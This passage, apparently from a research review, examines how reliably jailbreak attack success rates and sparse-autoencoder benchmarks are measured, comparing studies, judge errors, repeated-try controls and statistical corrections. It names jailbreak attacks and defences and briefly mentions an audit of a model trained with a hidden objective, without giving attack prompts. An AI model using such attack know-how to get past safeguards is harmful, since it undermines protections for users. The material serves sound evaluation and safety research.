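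CASCADE's most useful addition is a control that sends the unaltered harmful requests as many times as the attacks are tried. Luo and Han divided the attacks into five groups and allowed every attack in a group the same number of tries, from 5 to 80 depending on the group. They counted a behaviour as a success if any try passed the judge. Averaged over six models, the plain requests succeeded on 22.7% of behaviours with five tries and 36.8% with 80. Against Vicuna, an older open model, 80 plain tries succeeded on 98% of behaviours, more than any of the four attacks given 80 tries. One of those attacks, TAP, succeeded on 75%, which would have looked effective without the control.

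Seven attacks appear in both studies. The table gives their success rates in per cent, with the number of tries that Luo and Han allowed.

| Attack | Security Cube, average of ten models | CASCADE, average of six models | Security Cube, GPT-3.5 | CASCADE, GPT-3.5 | Tries in CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6 | 76.2 | 83.0 | 95.0 | 80 |
| LLM-Adaptive | 57.7 | 59.2 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 15 |
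| CodeAttack | 54.6 | 86.7 | 49.5 | 100.0 | 36 |
| GPTFuzzer | 52.2 | 49.2 | 92.5 | 69.0 | 80 |
| PAP | 48.6 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 59.0 | 80 |
| FlipAttack | 41.5 | 69.5 | 62.0 | 100.0 | 36 |
| MultiJail | 29.7 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 95.0 | 36 |

The rankings agree only loosely. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.43 on the averages. ReNeLLM comes first or second in both studies, but GPTFuzzer falls from fourth to last and FlipAttack rises from sixth to third. The different mix of models does not explain this, because the agreement is worse on GPT-3.5 alone, where the rank correlation is about −0.2. (With seven attacks and several scores at 100%, neither correlation is precise.)

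The number of attempts probably explains much of the disagreement. CodeAttack, FlipAttack and MultiJail average 28 to 32 points higher in CASCADE than in Security Cube, while the other four attacks differ by less than ten. When Xu and colleagues measured token use against a Llama model, the same three attacks used the fewest tokens of the 13, so they probably made few attempts. Luo and Han gave each of them 36 attempts. Attacks that already include a long search had less to gain from extra attempts. Luo and Han also replaced some of the language models that generate prompts for ReNeLLM and GPTFuzzer with cheaper ones, which may have lowered those two attacks' scores.

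Luo and Han conclude that no single defence is best against every attack. Xu and colleagues rate Hidden State Guard, a filter that reads a model's internal activations, as the most effective of the five defences they compared, although it cut the success of two attacks by less than half. The effect of SelfReminder, which adds a safety reminder to the model's instructions, varies widely with the model it protects. In Security Cube it reduced attack success by an average of 91% on a Llama model and 31% on a Mistral model. Luo and Han found an 18% reduction on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reminder works only if the model already has strong safety training. A paper introducing this defence could therefore report very different levels of protection depending on which model it used.

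Luo and Han also tested combinations of defences. The most protective combination cut attack success by 97.4% on the two older models they used to select it. On a set of 200 HarmBench behaviours, only 13.5% of which overlapped with the original set, it cut attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This is good evidence that the result carries over to new requests and models, but weaker evidence about new attacks, because they used the same five attacks throughout and had chosen them for their success against undefended models.

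Like HarmBench's first comparison, each of these re-runs makes its own results comparable. Combining results across the re-runs raises the original problem again, because each of the three teams used a different test set and a different rule for the number of tries.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Researchers who re-run SAE methods usually compare SAEs with simpler tools that do the same job, to find out whether SAEs are worth using. Three studies from early 2025 did this for steering, probing and detecting harmful requests.

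Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for steering, which means changing a model's internal activations so that its responses express a chosen concept. They used two sizes of the Gemma 2 model and took the concepts from existing descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. This should have favoured the SAEs. A language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept (*c*), followed the user's instruction (*r*) and read fluently (*f*). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

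$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/r+1/f},$$

and is zero if any rating is zero. A method that forces the concept into every sentence but produces gibberish therefore gets nothing.

SAEs averaged 0.165 on this scale. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894. Among methods that change activations, a very simple one called difference-in-means averaged 0.239. It takes texts with and without the concept and subtracts one average activation from the other:

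$$d=\bar{x}_{\text{with}}-\bar{x}_{\text{without}}.$$

The same direction can also detect the concept in new text. Wu and colleagues tested this by measuring how often a method scores a text with the concept higher than a text without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Difference-in-means averaged 0.942 and SAEs averaged 0.695.

The SAEs did worse partly because of how their latents were chosen. Difference-in-means learns from labelled examples, whereas the SAE method relied on a written description of each latent, which may be wrong. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent instead, detection improved considerably, but steering did not. They also tested their own method, ReFT-r1, which averaged 0.543 on steering. They had an advantage in testing it on a benchmark they built, as the builders of HarmBench did with R2D2, but this does not affect the results for prompting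 and difference-in-means.

Later work narrowed the gap in steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, argue that researchers had been choosing latents for the wrong property. Some latents respond to a concept in the text a model reads, others push the model to write about it, and few do both well. Removing latents with little effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as effective. Tripling the original average would give about 0.5, close to ReFT-r1 but well below prompting. The improvement applies to the latents that pass the filter, so it does not show that SAEs can steer towards every concept in the benchmark. Methods without SAEs improved too. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that a new training method brought steering much closer to prompting.

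Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs add anything to existing probing methods. For each of their 113 datasets, they trained several ordinary classifiers on the model's raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and used validation data to pick the best. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. If SAEs captured something the other methods missed, the classifiers chosen the second time should do better on held-out test data.

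Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help most under difficult conditions, so they tested them with scarce training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes performed best on some individual datasets, but adding them to the candidate methods brought no consistent improvement under any of these conditions. The team also looked at uses where SAEs had seemed promising, such as finding mislabelled data and spurious correlations. Simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results there once the team tried them properly, so reporting only the SAE results would have been accurate but misleading.

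Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trained probes to recognise harmful intent in users' requests for *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They tested the probes on requests similar to the training data and on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect on both. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

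The team then trained SAEs on chat data, in case the original training data had contained too little of it, and this closed about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the activations themselves, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority but keep SAEs as one tool among several. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both this report and the probing study, so the two are not independent. But Nanda also co-wrote SAEBench and the Matryoshka paper, and the team had released a large public collection of SAEs, so they had little reason to want this result.

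The main reply is that these tasks do not suit SAEs. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that anyone who can name a concept and label examples of it should train a probe or write a prompt. An SAE needs no labels, so its advantage should appear when nobody knows what to look for. They point to uses such as generating hypotheses from large collections of text. Several of them had built HypotheSAEs for this purpose, and it found about twice as many statistically significant patterns in real datasets as the methods they compared it with.

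This argument fits the negative results well, and the DeepMind team itself found SAEs fairly helpful for noticing faults in datasets. The direct evidence that SAEs help with discovery is weaker. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a concealed goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but they used attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data as well as SAEs, so the exercise did not isolate what the SAEs contributed.

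Discovery is also harder to score than steering or probing, because there is usually no list of concepts a method should find. Most of SAEBench's measures start from concepts that people have already labelled, such as professions and first letters. If Peng and colleagues are right, a higher score on those measures shows improvement at tasks where a simpler tool is often the better choice.

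## Checks of jailbreak scores against human judgement

Fang and colleagues could reproduce most published attack success rates (ASRs). To check whether the judges behind those rates are right, a person has to read the responses and compare their own verdicts with the judge's. Several teams published such audits in 2026. The audits can be interpreted using Chouldechova and colleagues' two conditions for comparing ASRs, which are that the quantities are comparable and the measurement is valid.

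### Rates that measure different quantities

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds on a request drawn from some population of harmful requests. The definition of that probability includes the rule for combining several tries, so two papers with different rules estimate different probabilities. Collecting more data makes each estimate more precise but does not remove this difference.

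Generation Exploitation outperformed GCG in a comparison that gave it 392 chances to succeed on each request and gave GCG only one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 chances, using the prompts it produced during its own search.

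Generation Exploitation varies the target model's sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Its inventors concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. To find out where the method's high score came from, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. For Llama 2 13B, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

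A simplified case explains how this can happen. Suppose that at a low temperature two requests out of ten always succeed and the other eight never do. One response to each gives a success rate of 20%, and so do 49. If at a high temperature all ten requests succeed 20% of the time, one response to each still gives 20% on average, but with 49 responses nearly every request succeeds at least once. Higher temperatures spread the successes over more requests, and the any-try rule rewards that. (On the smaller Llama 2 7B, the single-response rate rose as well, so the settings had some effect of their own.)

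The same problem affects claims that an attack works better than no attack. An earlier comparison of 17 attacks gave each attack about 50 tries per request, but gave the unaltered requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the earlier comparison, the best attack reached 88% on this model, and most of the others reached less than 60%.

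The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues also showed that many of the 160 requests were harmless or borderline, so the 83% is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. It does show that 50 tries at a plain request can score about as well as a sophisticated attack. Luo and Han later got a similar result on Vicuna with their control. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers who score a new attack by its best result over many tries show that it beats plain requests with the same number of tries.

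### A shared judge that treats models differently

A suite can set the number of tries, but using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The expected ASR is TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α), so it depends on the judge's error rates as well as on the true success rate α. In the constructed example where two equally vulnerable models score 60% and 46%, the error rates are as follows.

| | First model | Second model |
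|---|---|---|
| True success rate, α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real successes accepted, TPR | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Failures accepted, FPR | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy of the judge | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Out of 100 responses from each model, 50 are real successes and the judge makes 20 mistakes. For the first model, it misses 5 successes and counts 15 failures as successes, so the count rises from 50 to 60. For the second, it misses 12 successes and counts 8 failures as successes, so the count falls to 46. The judge is 80% accurate on both models, so a paper that reports only accuracy, even separately for each model, would not show that the judge raises one count and lowers the other.

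Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such differences occur in practice. They cite an attack paper in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When an OpenAI model judged the attack, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models. A judge can also treat attacks unequally. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to the request, which may cause the target model to produce irrelevant text that a judge wrongly counts as a success.

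They also question HarmBench's fixed response length, which Mazeika and colleagues chose because the ASR varied with length. Adding words to the end of a harmful response rarely makes it harmless, so the ASR more likely varies because the judge's error rates change with length. A limit of 512 tokens would then keep those error rates steady without eliminating the errors.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on all 520 AdvBench requests against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. One of them labelled the 1,040 responses by hand, and they then applied eight judges to the same responses. By the human labels, the two models were about equally vulnerable. Six judges also put the models within one percentage point of each other, but the HarmBench judge's results for the two models differed by more than one point, as did those of OpenAI's moderation tool.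 The counts in this table are derived from the rates and errors that Wan and colleagues report.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes by the human labels | 22 (4.2%) | 26 (5.0%) |
| HarmBench judge: successes recognised | 17 | 10 |
| HarmBench judge: failures passed | 6 | 0 |
| HarmBench judge: reported ASR | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation: successes recognised | 7 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation: failures passed | 11 | 34 |
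| OpenAI Moderation: reported ASR | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Researchers using the HarmBench judge could conclude that Llama 3 is the safer model, while those using OpenAI's tool could conclude the opposite. The numbers are small, and only the gap measured with OpenAI's tool remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Of the 16 successful Llama 3 jailbreaks that the HarmBench judge missed, 14 involved requests for misinformation, such as fake news. Of the 34 failed Llama 3 jailbreaks that OpenAI's tool counted as successes, 32 were refusals, because the tool receives only the response and reacts to words such as "bomb".

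Some of these mismatches arise because definitions differ. Under Wan and colleagues' criterion for human judgement, instructions for weapons or hacking count as successes even if they would not work, but fake news counts only if it could plausibly cause harm. Another annotator might use a different criterion. Of the 76 papers they reviewed on testing models with attacks, only five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left it to the judge. If a paper doesn't define success, nobody can establish whether its judge made a mistake.

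Large differences between attacks are safer to rely on. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that alters the model's internals, and all eight judges ranked it above GCG, by margins of 58 to 91 percentage points.

### How often judges agree with people

Ran and colleagues used their JailbreakEval toolkit to run 20 judges and one vote on 5,000 labelled responses from the existing datasets Safe-RLHF and JAILJUDGE. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 90%. The least accurate judge, a phrase list, recognised none of the successes in Safe-RLHF and was right 42% of the time only because 42% of the responses were failures. The GCG paper's phrase list counted almost every response as a success and was 59% accurate.

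The best judge depended on the dataset. A classifier called Beaver-7B came first on Safe-RLHF with 89% accuracy but scored 82% on JAILJUDGE. A GPT model with written instructions came first on JAILJUDGE with 90% but scored 79% on Safe-RLHF. The vote, which combined the five judges with the best average performance, came second on both, with 81% on Safe-RLHF and 86% on JAILJUDGE. A researcher who chose a judge for its accuracy on one dataset could therefore have picked a worse judge for the other.

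Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four judges against 596 HarmBench responses, each labelled by three human annotators. By majority vote, the annotators considered about 45% of the responses successful. Gao reports each judge's precision (the share of the responses it accepts that are real successes) and recall (the TPR). Combined with the 45% figure, these imply the success rate that each judge would have reported for the same responses.

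| Judge | Precision | TPR | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

An attack paper could therefore have reported anything from 3% to 53%. The low figures come from small general-purpose models given short instructions that Gao did not tune, so they are a poor guide to how larger judges perform. In JailbreakBench's own test, Llama-3-70B agreed with experts about 90% of the time. The HarmBench judge also had an advantage, because its builders validated it on this dataset.

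A judge's performance on one set of responses may not carry over to another. The table gives results for two widely used judges. The figures from Wan and colleagues are calculated from their error counts.

| Judge | Audit | Responses | TPR | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | Gao | HarmBench validation set | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| HarmBench judge | Wan and colleagues | GCG on two Llama models | 56% | 82% | 97% |
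| Llama Guard 3 | Ran and colleagues | Safe-RLHF | 52% | 96% | 71% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Ran and colleagues | JAILJUDGE | 81% | 67% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Wan and colleagues | GCG on two Llama models | 94% | 69% | 98% |

Llama Guard 3 detected about half of the successful jailbreaks in one dataset and nearly all in another. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), it agreed with the human raters' consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five of its errors were failed jailbreaks that it classified as successful. The audits used different criteria for human judgement, which probably explains part of the variation.

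The HarmBench judge had its highest accuracy on Wan and colleagues' 1,040 responses, although it missed nearly half of the successes there. Of these responses, 992 were failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have been 95% accurate. When attacks rarely work, accuracy mostly measures whether a judge can recognise a refusal. All eight judges rejected the same 918 responses and accepted the same 10. They disagreed about the remaining 112, which contained 39 of the 48 real successes.

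### Judge errors over many tries

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the largest of these audits, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) concentrated on the doubtful responses. They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 randomly chosen HarmBench behaviours. They labelled 2,370 responses themselves and had outside annotators label 4,272 more, on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or above counting as harmful. They then compared four judges' verdicts with these labels.

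They conclude that the judges do only slightly better than a coin flip on average. For example, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the judges' cut-off scores would not have helped much. For responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the JailJudge judge had a 0.48 to 0.64 chance, depending on the attack, of scoring a harmful response above a harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5.

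The comparison with a coin flip applies to a selected sample. To save effort, the team labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge had already flagged as harmful, and it balanced the numbers of harmful and harmless responses for the accuracy figures. This removed most of the plain refusals. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 responses and is right on all 900 refusals but on only 55 of the 100 doubtful responses. Its accuracy is 95.5% on the full set and 55% on the doubtful part. The same judge can therefore have a high published accuracy and a nearly random result in this audit.

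The doubtful responses still matter because they determine the score of any attack that makes many tries. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless response in 1,000 as a success, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is about 32% over 392 tries and more than 99.9% over 10,000. The Best-of-N attack (BoN) makes up to 10,000 tries at each behaviour, so a reported success may be one harmless response among thousands that the judge misclassified.

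The labels suggest that this happened often. The annotators considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper gives 22% as the harmless share, but its counts, and its remark that higher harm scores were rarer, indicate that this is the harmful share.) The pooled figure does not give the precision for any particular attack, because some attacks contributed many more responses than others.

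Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues then multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision for that attack. In one comparison, BoN had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged response had an independent 22% chance of being real, ten would give about 92% confidence that the attack had worked. Errors on the same behaviour are probably related, so the actual gain would be smaller.

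The paper says that many attacks inflate their success rates by exploiting judges' weaknesses. The evidence for this is good for BoN, but the study covers only five attacks, one of which is sending the plain request repeatedly. The team also found that responses did not become more harmful as the attacks' searches went on, though it acknowledges that its filter probably contributed to this result by removing most refusals from the early stages.

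### ReliableBench and the limits of voting

To reduce these errors, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues propose a test set called ReliableBench. They ranked the 100 behaviours by how accurately the four judges had classified the responses to each, and kept the top 41. Average accuracy rose to 70%. The paper gives the original figure as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

Part of this improvement comes from measuring it with the same labels the team used to choose the behaviours. Some of the 41 behaviours probably ranked high by luck and would do worse on new responses. But the team found the same general pattern across different attacks and models, so some behaviours do seem easier to judge than others. Even on the selected behaviours, the judges still got three in ten of these doubtful responses wrong.

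ReliableBench also changes which harms the success rate covers. Its paper gives subtle propaganda as an example of a harm that is more difficult to recognise than explicit violence. If a test set leaves out the harms that judges struggle with, its scores become more trustworthy but cover fewer kinds of harm, and a developer could improve them while neglecting the harms left out. StrongREJECT makes a similar trade-off by using requests whose answers are easy to recognise.

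Using several judges at once is a less restrictive remedy, but the audit found that it doesn't work well. The team measured agreement by

$$S=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where *p* is the share of judges that call a response harmful. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a split of three to one scores about 0.19, and an even split scores 0. For several behaviours the judges were nearly unanimous and still consistently disagreed with the human labels.

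The team also released a second dataset, JudgeStressTest, for people who build judges. It contains 971 responses that at most one of the four judges classified correctly. To check whether judges misclassify the same responses, the team used three judges to select responses and tested the fourth on them. In one case, the fourth judge's accuracy was 54% overall but 17% on responses that the other three had all misclassified. If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, its accuracy would have stayed near 54%. Taking a majority vote among the judges would therefore not correct the mistakes that most of them share.

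### Correcting a score for known errors

People who defend automated judges can reply that a biased instrument is still useful if its bias is known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. It solves the judge-error formula for the true success rate:

$$\hat{\alpha}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

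In the constructed example, the corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50 for the first model and (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50 for the second, so the correction removes the false difference.

To use the correction, researchers need a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have scored, from which they can estimate the two error rates. If it contains *m*₁ real successes and *m*₀ failures, and the test itself has *n* responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

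$$\frac{\dfrac{\mathrm{ASR}(1-\mathrm{ASR})}{n}+(1-\hat\alpha)^2\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}+\hat\alpha^2\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}.$$

The variance of the corrected estimate grows without limit as the judge's TPR and FPR approach each other, because the denominator approaches zero. If a judge accepts successes and failures equally often, its scores can't be corrected because they contain no information about the true success rate.

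Lee and colleagues give an example with a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.3 and a very large test set. If the raw score is 0.3, about 200 labelled examples are enough for a confidence interval narrower than 0.1. So few are needed because a raw score equal to the FPR implies a true rate of zero, and the interval cannot extend below zero. By the same formula, a raw score of 0.5 would need nearly 900 labels, split equally between successes and failures. Lee and colleagues also show how to reduce the number of labels needed by labelling more of whichever type contributes most to the uncertainty.

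Gao recommends the simpler correction that Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues used, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision. This removes false successes but does not restore real ones that the judge missed. It works well for the HarmBench judge on Gao's data, lowering the ASR from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. For the Qwen2.5-7B judge, it barely changes the ASR, from 8% to just under 8%, because, as Gao acknowledges, that judge's problem is missed successes.

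Precision also depends on how often the attack works. With the HarmBench judge's error rates in Gao's data, precision is about 84% when 45% of responses are real successes, but would be only 24% if 5% were real successes. Researchers who use this correction therefore need to measure precision separately for each attack and model. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues did so, but they labelled only flagged responses, so they could not estimate how many successes the judge missed.

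The defenders also argue that one audit of a shared judge serves every paper that uses it. When each paper has its own judge, nobody is likely to check them all. The HarmBench judge has received so much scrutiny partly because many papers use it and anyone can download it. JailbreakBench also stores responses, so researchers can rescore them when somebody finds a fault in the judge.

Reusing one audit for several models works only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test on language models' answers to biology questions in which a correction applied the judge's error rates for one model to both, producing a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A mismatch in error rates distorts the result more when the judge is weaker.

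The same thing happens with Wan and colleagues' data. Across the two Llama models, the HarmBench judge correctly labelled 27 of 48 successes and wrongly labelled 6 of 992 failures as successes. Correcting both models' scores with these pooled rates gives 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3, whereas the human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%. The correction widened the false gap from 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points, and readers would probably trust the corrected figures more than the raw ones.

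An audit is therefore more useful if it reports errors separately for each model, attack and type of request, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) partly does this. It compared a set of three automated evaluators with human labels on 600 responses. The evaluators agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of responses but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. They missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If half the attacks in each field truly succeeded, and the evaluators counted no failed attacks as successes, they would report success rates of about 34% in biology and 44% in cybersecurity. A reader who knows the error rates can allow for that difference.

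Each new model or attack would still need some fresh labels. Lee and colleagues' examples suggest that a reasonably precise correction takes a few hundred labels per model. That is a lot for one paper, but if the labels are public, a later team testing a new attack on the same models would need to label only the responses to its own attack.

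## Checks of the SAEBench metrics against noise, known answers and random baselines

Nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found the right latents, so Chanin tested SAEBench's metrics for properties that any good measure of quality should have. A score should barely change when the same SAE is scored twice, rise during training, distinguish between different SAEs, and agree with the right answer when it is known. He applied these tests to six metrics: the two versions of sparse probing, SCR, TPP, automated interpretation and RAVEL. He left out absorption because it measures only one fault, and unlearning because it needs a chat model.

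He co-wrote SAEBench, so he had little reason to want it to do badly. He also co-wrote SynthSAEBench, which supplied the known answers, so part of the audit uses one of his suites to check another.

### Scoring the same SAE again

Scoring an SAE involves randomness at several steps, such as sampling latents and training probes. Chanin scored a published 65,000-latent SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times, each with a different random seed. The SAE stayed the same, so any spread in its scores is noise from reseeding.

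He then worked out how far apart two SAEs must score before a researcher can call one better. If single scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between single scores for two equally good SAEs has a standard deviation of σ√2. With only five runs, he had an estimate of σ, called *s*, and not its true value. He allowed for this by using the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which raises the usual 95% multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78. The smallest reliable difference is then

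$$|\Delta|^{*}=t_{0.025,\,4}\cdot s\sqrt{2}\approx 3.93\,s.$$

For sparse probing with one latent, *s* was 0.009, so the threshold is 0.035. If one SAE scores 0.722 and another scores 0.745, the difference of 0.023 is below the threshold, so a researcher who scored each SAE once cannot tell them apart.

The table gives the thresholds for several metrics. Those for TPP, and for SCR with 20 latents off, are calculated from Chanin's standard deviations.

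| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents off | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 20 latents off | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents off | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
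| TPP, 20 latents off | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself, including with 20 latents turned off, the setting used for SAEBench's main results. SCR can detect smaller differences relative to its score. Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs scored 30–40% higher on it than other designs. On a score of 0.263, a 30% lead is about 0.08, more than twice SCR's smallest reliable difference, so noise from reseeding is unlikely to explain it.

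Scoring each SAE several times and averaging the results lowers the threshold. Chanin puts it at about 1.6*s* for three scorings and 1.0*s* for five, but these figures are too low. His own formula gives about 2.27*s* and 1.46*s*. In the sparse probing example, three scorings would lower the threshold to 0.020, and the difference of 0.023 would just exceed it.

He repeated this on three more published SAEs, including one for GPT-2 and one for a Llama model, and found a similar pattern. Standard deviations differed by up to about a factor of two between SAEs, so he recommends recalculating the threshold when a comparison is close.

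These thresholds cover only scoring noise. They can show that one particular SAE scores higher than another, but a claim that one *design* is better also has to allow for differences between training runs.

### Scores during training

Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Automated interpretation, the main RAVEL score and both versions of sparse probing rose as training progressed, but SCR and TPP often fell.

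Whether scores rose or fell during training depended on how many latents the test switched off. TPP rose for all four SAEs with 10 off and fell for all four with 50 or more off. SCR also fell for all four with 50 or more off, and it fell for both BatchTopK SAEs with 10 off, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. A researcher using SCR at its standard setting could therefore conclude that training was making an SAE worse. Chanin makes the same complaint about TPP in his introduction without qualification, but TPP improved at the setting he calls standard.

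He treats a falling score as a sign that the metric responds to something other than quality. This assumes that more training makes an SAE better, which is doubtful because Karvonen and colleagues had found that absorption tends to get worse with training. If a concept gradually spreads over more latents, switching off a fixed number of them should remove less of it, so part of the fall in SCR could be a real loss of quality. The falling scores are some evidence against the metric, but weaker evidence than a comparison with known answers.

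### Telling similar SAEs apart

The same four SAEs were also an easy test of whether a metric can separate different designs. Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the fluctuation within each SAE's training run. The ratio was about 14 for mean squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for sparse probing with one latent and 1.8 for automated interpretation. SCR reached 3.5 to 3.9 with 20 or fewer latents turned off, so it separated these SAEs more consistently than RAVEL did, at 2.6. A high ratio doesn't show that a metric measures the right thing.

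Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike. For a harder test, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed only in how many inner dictionary sizes the software drew at each training step. He trained each variant three times from different seeds, for 300 million tokens, and scored it repeatedly along the way. This let him split the variance of each metric into three parts, due to the variant, the training seed and the fluctuation between snapshots of one run. He then calculated the variant's share:

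$$\frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}}+V_{\text{seed}}+V_{\text{snapshot}}}.$$

In simulations of pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials, so he took a higher share as reliable evidence of a real difference. Only seven of 34 scores exceeded 0.20. He classes four of the seven as reconstruction metrics, although one of these measures the fraction of latents that are alive. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL. Twelve more scores fell between 0.10 and 0.20, which he considers weak evidence.

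For sparse probing with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%. Scoring the same SAEs again would not help much here, because most of the noise comes from training, which is also the step that takes the most compute. On nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents turned off, a different variant did best with each of the three seeds. If the best variant had been random, this would have happened on about 13 of the 34. Chanin therefore offers the nine cases only as an illustration, but they show how a paper based on a single training run could report a best variant that would change with another seed.

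The metrics may also have failed to separate the variants because they were about equally good. Mean squared error ranked the variants in the same order for every seed, so they did differ in reconstruction, but nobody knows whether their latents differed in quality. The result is a good reason not to use these scores to choose between such close variants, but it does not show that the metrics would miss a larger improvement.

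Using several metrics together did not solve the problem. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 on the four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 on the Matryoshka variants. For these variants, the rankings from sparse probing with one latent and with ten were negatively correlated (−0.4). A researcher who slightly changes an SAE design therefore has a good chance of finding a metric on which the new version scores better.

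The most reliable metric overall was sae-probes, a later addition to the suite. Chanin attributes this to its larger collection of datasets and its cross-validated probes, and suggests improving the other metrics in the same way. Even sae-probes separated the Matryoshka variants only weakly, and the variant explained at most about a quarter of the variance.

### Artificial data with known features

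A metric could pass all these tests and still measure the wrong thing. To check for that, researchers need SAEs whose true quality they can calculate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench for this purpose. It replaces the language model with a program that generates artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in a space of 768 dimensions:

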